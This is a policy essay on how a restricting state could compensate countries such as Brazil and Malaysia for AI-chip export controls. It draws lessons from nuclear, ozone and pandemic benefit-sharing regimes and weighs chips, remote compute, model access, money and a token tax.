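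The suppliers made the charge harder to answer in 2008, when they exempted India from their own rule. Carnegie Endowment (2016) dates the confusion about the group's purpose to that decision. India could now buy foreign reactors and keep its bombs, while countries that had given up the bomb in return for access got no better terms. Powerful suppliers had also ignored the rule before. After the Cold War, Russia exported nuclear equipment to India and China exported it to Pakistan, although neither buyer had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

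The suppliers have a reasonable defence. Article IV does not oblige anyone to sell a particular plant, and a treaty against nuclear weapons can hardly require members to sell the means of making them. *Nuclear Policy 101* (2021), a set of course materials, calls the popular view that the treaty rests equally on peaceful technology, non-proliferation and disarmament "diplomatically convenient", and argues that it hides the fears of spreading weapons and arms races that drove the negotiations. If this is right, a country's main benefit from giving up nuclear weapons is that its neighbours give them up too. The complaint of unfairness can also be self-serving. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, observes that India criticised the system as discriminatory while it was building weapons.

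The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives only weak support to the claim that sharing benefits improves compliance. Developing countries have complained for decades that the bargain has been broken, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A few members have cheated, but the great majority have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Fear of a neighbour's bomb and of American sanctions probably explains more of this compliance than benefits such as radiotherapy machines do.

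In May 2026, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) cites experts who think this has diminished the treaty's legitimacy. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran, so the failure should not be blamed mainly on Article IV, which covers peaceful uses. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over peaceful uses, as well as over disarmament and non-proliferation.

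### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year (according to NDC Partnership's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*) got more time to comply and later got money from the Multilateral Fund. The other members pay into the fund, which began work in 1991.

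The fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals, meaning the extra cost of doing without them, less any savings. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* contains an official list of the costs that count. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $900,000 of new equipment. Over the two years that the fund covers, the factory also pays $150,000 a year more for a safer coolant but saves a total of $100,000 on electricity. The incremental cost is $900,000 + $300,000 − $100,000, or $1.1 million. The costs are "agreed" because the fund's executive committee reviews each project before the fund pays.

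The fund has also paid some companies to switch more than once. Many replaced CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The rules for reducing HFCs, as reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, let these companies get money for another conversion on the same terms as for a first one. A Malaysian company that bought chips under the old export rules might want similar help adapting to new ones.

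By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, which had disbursed $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. These countries have completely phased out CFCs and several other groups of chemicals, and should phase out HCFCs by 2030. The Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries worldwide had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Measurements of one by-product, HFC-23, still do not match what countries report, so some official figures may overstate progress.

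Cheap substitutes and the small number of companies making the chemicals also helped the treaty succeed, but the fund very probably affected which countries joined. China and India stayed out of the 1987 treaty and joined only after governments had agreed to set up the fund. This is much better evidence for the compliance claim than anything in the nuclear case.

The fund is weaker evidence for the legitimacy claim because it mostly covers compliance costs, which is closer to compensation than to a share in the chemical industry's profits. It has approved about $3.7 billion for large users of the chemicals and only $350 million for small users. An AI fund on this model would pay Malaysia far more than Niger, although Niger needs the help more.

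The fund's income also depends on its donors. In 2023 they agreed a three-year budget of $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions. For 2027 to 2029 they agreed only $695 million, of which $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years. Expert advisers had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The leftover money suggests the fund could not use everything it had, so some of the cut may do little harm. But the agreed budget covers at most 57 per cent of the estimated need, and developing countries are still required to give up the chemicals.

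### Pathogens in return for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. This probably put everyone at risk, as critics said, but Indonesia's complaint led to a 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses and vaccines. WHO members are now trying to extend the idea to other diseases.

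WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty, on 20 May 2025, but left its most disputed part for an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The two sides of the exchange are meant to be "on equal footing", according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). No state can sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

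Under the agreement, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its production in a pandemic, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. These figures come from *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. A company making 50 million doses a month would therefore aim to supply 10 million, including at least 5 million free. The unfinished annex has to define which manufacturers take part.

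The hardest dispute is over whether companies must sign contracts. *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (Hindustan Times, July) reports that developed countries have argued for anonymous access to genetic sequences. Nobody could then identify the company that used a sequence and ask it for vaccines. Researchers can fairly object that registration and contracts could slow their work at the start of an outbreak, but developing countries have good reason to distrust a promise that no named company has made. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the September round called for contracts.

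*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports that countries were moving closer in September but had reached no consensus, even on basic definitions. They were still debating what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases may take part, and whom the scheme's advisory group should report to.

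The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text. Negotiators reported "significant progress" on both halves of the exchange, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), and planned more sessions for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target, a year after the original deadline. A finished annex would not bind the United States, because it has left the WHO.

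Developing countries can hold out for contracts because vaccine makers need their samples. Excluded countries have less to bargain with over AI, but Brazil, for example, can offer inspections and information about smugglers, and it could ask for a written promise in return.

### What countries had agreed to

| Scheme | Had the countries it restricts agreed? |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, by joining it |
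| Nuclear Suppliers Group | No, the suppliers set the guidelines among themselves |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, every member of the United Nations has joined |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not yet, since no country can sign it |
| November 2026 chip rule | No |

Countries did not always join these treaties freely. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty within about two years of India's test, and *The Smiling Buddha effect* attributes this to threats from the United States and Canada, both major nuclear suppliers. The Montreal Protocol bans its members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Still, countries could read these treaties, argue over the wording and refuse to join, as India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

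The chip rule most resembles the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which are the least accepted of the precedents. Its position is weaker in that the United States did not need other countries' agreement, whereas the suppliers had to agree with each other. But it is stronger in that no treaty promises Brazil access to AI chips, so the United States has not broken a bargain by restricting them.

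A share of the benefits can't fully replace consent. A country's acceptance of a deal is some evidence that the deal is good enough, whereas a restricting state that decides alone has to guess what the country needs and is likely to guess in its own favour. If it imposes a restriction without consent, the best it can do is make an offer afterwards. For example, Washington could keep its licence requirement for Brazil for now, but offer faster licences and a share in certain models in return for inspections. Brazil could turn this down and be no worse off than it is today. If it accepted, it would have agreed to at least part of the arrangement.

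### The right to share in science

The strongest legal argument for sharing benefits rests on a human right rather than a bargain. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 members, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Article 2(1) requires states to work towards the covenant's rights as far as their resources allow, including through international assistance and cooperation.

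*Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) concludes from these articles that closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries is a legal duty, not charity. It proposes judging AI policies by who benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own. The November 2026 rule does poorly on all four counts for Brazil, although Brazilians benefit somewhat if it makes AI safer.

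The argument has serious limits. The United States signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, so it is not legally binding there. Lawyers disagree about how much a state owes to people outside its territory, and the term "cooperation" does not specify an amount of chips or money. Article 15 also protects the interests of inventors, which Nvidia and Anthropic could cite. Article 4 allows laws that limit these rights to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", which could cover a well-designed safety rule.

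The argument is stronger as a moral one, because the right does not depend on a US signature. It would support the justice claim directly, and it also helps the legitimacy claim, since a state that ignores people's rights when it could easily respect them has weak grounds for asking for their cooperation.

The covenant gives this right to people, not to governments or data-centre companies. A patient in Recife can appeal to it if her hospital cannot get a model that would find her tumour earlier, but YTL Power's shareholders can't use it to recover their losses. The patient needs the model to work and stay available, and whether its chips are in Brazil or Virginia matters little to her.

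## Forms that compensation and benefit-sharing could take

A restricting state could offer compensation as chips, remote computing power, models, or money and training. No single form would suit both a hospital in Recife, which needs a model that works, and a Brazilian data-centre company, which needs chips it can rent out.

| Form | Loss it replaces | Danger it brings back | Who can take it back | What the recipient needs first |
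|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or a data centre under safeguards | The ability to train and run models at home, and the business of renting out compute | Smuggling and dangerous training | Nobody can easily remove installed chips, but the supplier can stop spare parts and later deliveries | Electricity, cooling, engineers |
| Remote computing power | Compute for research and services | Dangerous training, but not smuggling | The cloud company or its government, within hours | A good connection, engineers |
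| Access to models | AI services | Misuse, especially of downloaded weights | The developer or its government, but nobody once users have the weights | Devices, a connection, trained users |
| Money or training | Lost income and skills | Little, though money can free resources for other projects | The donor, until it has paid | Honest administration, and jobs for the people trained |

Apart from money, the forms that are safest for the restricting state are usually the ones it can most easily take back.

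### Chips under safeguards

A country that has lost access to chips will often want to be compensated in chips. The restricting state could supply them on condition that the data centre admits inspectors and keeps records of its customers. But granting a licence only lifts the restriction on a sale. If Washington approved a Brazilian order after six months, it would still have to add something, such as a discount, to compensate the buyer for the delay.

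Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making chip imports conditional on a certificate. Each state would regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check these regulations, and a treaty would let only certified states import advanced chips. Each chip would have a number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where they should be. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

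Brazil would probably prefer such a treaty to the November 2026 rule, because it would know what it had to do and, in principle, American developers would face the same checks. The agency would also have a duty to promote access and benefit-sharing. However, a country with no frontier developers might struggle to set up a regulator for them, so it would need a simpler certificate.

No such treaty exists. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule even removed an authorisation that let foreign data centres qualify in advance. The closest remaining arrangement is the list of pre-approved buyers in the Emirates, which Washington could extend to other countries without a treaty.

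### Computing power at a distance

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that states could pool computing power, on the model of CERN. Governments, charities or cloud companies could also subsidise compute for developers in poor countries. Experienced users could rent bare hardware, and beginners could rent a service with the software already set up.

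A customer who rents a chip remotely can't smuggle it. The customer could still train a dangerous model on it, but the chip's owner can see that a job is unusually large and stop it. The owner can also stop a harmless job if the owner's government tells it to.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, partly funded by development banks. It also recommends open standards and "portable workloads", so that users can move their work to another supplier. This would reduce dependence on any one company, though not by much if every supplier were American. The paper estimates that training a single large language model costs $300 million to $400 million, so a shared centre would probably be more useful for adapting and running existing models.

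### Access to models

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it to societies that lack it. They compare it to Gavi, which helps poor countries get vaccines. They identify two main obstacles, which are that a general-purpose model useful for chemistry can also be used to make poisons, and that many of the intended users lack the education and infrastructure to benefit. They also suggest, more tentatively, that access could persuade states to accept common safety rules.

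The Collaborative seems to have remained a proposal. But in 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel similar to another of the paper's ideas, an international scientific commission on AI.

The paper also makes a comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank, which holds a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. This gives them less reason to enrich uranium themselves. A similar reserve for AI could keep a few strong models running for hospitals and cyber defenders whose supplier had cut them off. A reserve of American models on American servers would have helped little in June 2026, so the reserve would need its own copies of the models and the legal right to keep using them.

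A cheaper step is for companies to charge less for AI subscriptions in low-income countries, as Netflix does for its own service. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average monthly income in low-income countries. However, customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

*Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which examines how funding affects the use of AI in science, argues that subsidised access to companies' models lets more people take part but makes them more dependent on those companies. It favours open weights and regional computing centres instead. This is good advice for a university that needs to repeat an experiment in five years, but a clinic may care more about having the best model today.

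### Money and training

Money is the most flexible form, because the recipient can spend it on chips, subscriptions or something unrelated to AI. It also seems the least likely to intensify an AI race. According to Dennis and colleagues, in some models of competition, sharing technology can bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. By contrast, a state that expects a share of the winner's profits has less to fear from losing.

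The difficulty is getting anyone to pay. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, asked AI companies to promise in advance a share of any profits above a very high threshold. Because any payment would come later, such a promise costs a company little at first, but shareholders may fight it when payment is due. OpenAI had a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and reserved the rest for a non-profit. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, some of which its non-profit foundation holds.

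Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Their record on aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

The benefits of training last longer than those of a subscription, but the people trained may leave the country. According to a figure that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. Training is also too slow to help a company that is waiting for servers now.

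### Chips for Peace

The proposal that comes closest to paying countries for a restriction is O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. The name alludes to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate their own frontier AI so that it does not cause a catastrophe
- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with members in the global South
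- to keep dangerous capabilities away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

O'Keefe says that sharing the benefits would compensate states for the burdens of the other two commitments. The states that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute. Recipients would take the lead in choosing among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash.

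O'Keefe mainly worries that a country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. The supplier can limit the damage by delivering gradually. If it promised 10,000 chips over five years and delivered 2,000 a year, a country that left after one year would keep only 2,000. But gradual delivery also makes it easier for the supplier to break its promise. If the United States stopped after the first year, the recipient would have agreed to five years of rules but received only a fifth of the chips. A deposit held by a neutral bank would protect both sides better, since the bank could pay either side if the other broke the agreement.

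The United States has not adopted the package in *Chips for Peace*. It has extended its export controls since 2024 but has not tied them to an international commitment to share the benefits, which leaves countries such as Brazil without the compensation the paper proposes.

### A tax on the use of AI

*Position* proposes that countries without AI companies raise money themselves by taxing the use of AI models. Developers often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model processes, and a government would add a percentage to that charge. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers by AI companies above a certain revenue, so South African companies that buy Siglia's services for their own business would presumably not pay it.

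Revenue from a token tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so Brazil, Kenya or Greece could collect it even if the data centre is in Virginia. The cloud company running the model would count the tokens and report the tax. If outside checks of that count failed, the authorities would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the developer's system. The paper acknowledges that the less intrusive checks do not yet work reliably. A government could start with invoices and card payments, much as South Africa has done since 2014 to collect value-added tax on foreign digital services.

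The tax would raise the most where people spend the most on AI. If Brazilian consumers spent $500 million a year, a 10 per cent tax would raise $50 million. If consumers in Niger spent $1 million, it would raise $100,000, which might not cover the cost of collecting it. Brazilian users would bear part of the tax, as they would with any charge on developers. The tax would raise nothing from a model that a country has lost access to, so it would be least useful during a ban like the one in June 2026. Companies that run open models on their own chips could avoid it.

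The United States might also retaliate. It threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies, and Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks. *Position* recommends that willing countries act together, which would help Brazil if the European Union joined. On balance, the tax looks like a reasonable source of public revenue for middle-income countries with many AI users. But it is a poor substitute for compensation because the amount it raises is unrelated to what a restriction cost.

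### What Washington, Beijing and the UN are offering

The main American offer is a programme to export complete AI packages, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology. The Commerce Department received 78 applications and chose 33 groups of companies in November, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. American officials will promote the packages to foreign governments and other buyers. A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November.

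Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the chosen groups also get priority when the government reviews their exports. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) A Brazilian bank that buys a complete American package might therefore get its chips sooner than one that orders only the chips. This would help the bank but also reward it for buying more from American companies.

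The programme openly serves US interests. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* describes it as an effort to win foreign customers from Chinese rivals, particularly Huawei. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had advised the government to support useful AI applications abroad partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". On that view, supplying Brazil with a good medical model would also make Brazil less interested in building its own.

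Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) worry in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government will merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Such deals would not compensate Brazil, which would have had them without the programme. Even a subsidised loan only partly compensates, because the buyer has to repay it. The sums have also been small. Dennis and colleagues found that the US export bank authorised less than $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

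China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 promises "shared benefits", including AI infrastructure and services for developing countries. In July 2025 China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Chinese companies' free models are probably the most useful part of the offer, since an excluded country can download them without anyone's permission. China gains customers and diplomatic support, and its companies gain developers who build on their models. American restrictions make the offer more attractive, though China has no reason to describe it as compensation for them.

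The UN Secretary-General's proposed $3 billion fund would rely on voluntary contributions and pay countries according to need, regardless of how much they had lost through restrictions. The UN has an interest in development and in its own role in governing AI, but no market share to protect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a proposal from November, still recommends setting up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, which suggests that the money has not arrived.

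None of these offers compensates countries for being restricted. The American offer is mainly a sales programme, and the Chinese and UN offers would make as much sense without any US restrictions.

### What holds back AI in poorer countries

In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues cite a study that found that 47 per cent of people in the region's towns and cities had internet access, but only 12 per cent in the countryside did. A free AI model is of little use to a farmer without an internet connection, and putting chips in the capital does not provide that connection.

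Price is also an obstacle. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to a leading model each month and getting a million back cost about $18, or 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices per token have been falling quickly, so this obstacle may shrink without any benefit-sharing, but the cost of laying cables to villages will not fall nearly as fast.

Computing power alone probably helps little. Dennis and colleagues argue that developers also need data, technical staff and knowledge of how to train models, and that a large amount of one is worth much less without the others. Suppose a rural hospital in Ethiopia receives the server with eight H100s from the earlier example. The hospital also needs about 11 kilowatts of steady power, digital scans, someone to repair the machine, and a doctor who can treat the conditions the model detects. If any of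 these is missing, the server may sit unused. The argument is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing similar countries with and without donated chips.

*Open Science, Closed Models* argues that, for researchers, the gap between the global South and elsewhere is now mainly one of dependence rather than adoption. Scientists who can least afford local computing power have come to rely most on systems they cannot inspect or run themselves. The two findings are compatible because a university in Nairobi has electricity, an internet connection and trained staff, which a village clinic often lacks. Computing power is therefore much more useful to the university, while a donor helping the clinic should start with the connection.

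The countries that could use chips best, such as Brazil and Malaysia, are often not the poorest. Chips, or money to cover licence delays, would compensate these two. A donor who wants to help Niger should not decide what to give it based on what suits Brazil and Malaysia.

### Renting or owning in Brazil

Suppose Brazil's health ministry wants the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for four years, to run models for public hospitals. It can rent them from an American cloud company with a data centre in São Paulo, or buy them and put them in its own building. The prices below are assumptions.

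| | Renting from an American company | Owning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over four years, in constant use | $70 million, at $2 per chip per hour | $60 million, with $40 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to run |
| Cost if needed half the time | $35 million | Nearly $60 million |
| US licence under the November 2026 rule | Not needed for the supplier's chips | Needed |
| Risk of smuggling | Very low | Low, if inspectors can count the chips |
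| If Washington orders a cut-off | The service can stop within hours | The chips keep running, but repairs and updates become harder |

Renting is safer for Washington, quicker for the ministry, and cheaper unless the chips are in use most of the time. If the ministry cared only about its patients over the next year, it should rent.

A government may still refuse rented chips. The chips would be on Brazilian soil, but their owner would have to obey American orders, as Anthropic did in June. Under a 2018 law, American authorities with a warrant or similar legal order can also require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad. Brazilians have a particular reason to care about this, because documents leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company Petrobras. A Brazilian minister may therefore be willing to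 pay more and wait longer to keep hospital records on Brazilian-owned machines.

Owning the chips gives a ministry only limited independence. US law still covers them, the software comes from Nvidia, and the ministry will want new ones in about five years. But it would have those years to find another supplier, whereas a ministry that rents chips might have only a few hours.

The ministry could rent most of the computing power and own 100 chips, which would cost about $4 million to buy and install at the same price per chip. Using downloaded models, these chips could keep the most urgent hospital services running during a cut-off. Washington could approve an order of that size with little risk and ask for regular inspections in return. The arrangement would not satisfy a government that wants a national AI industry, because Brazilian companies would still rent from their American competitors.
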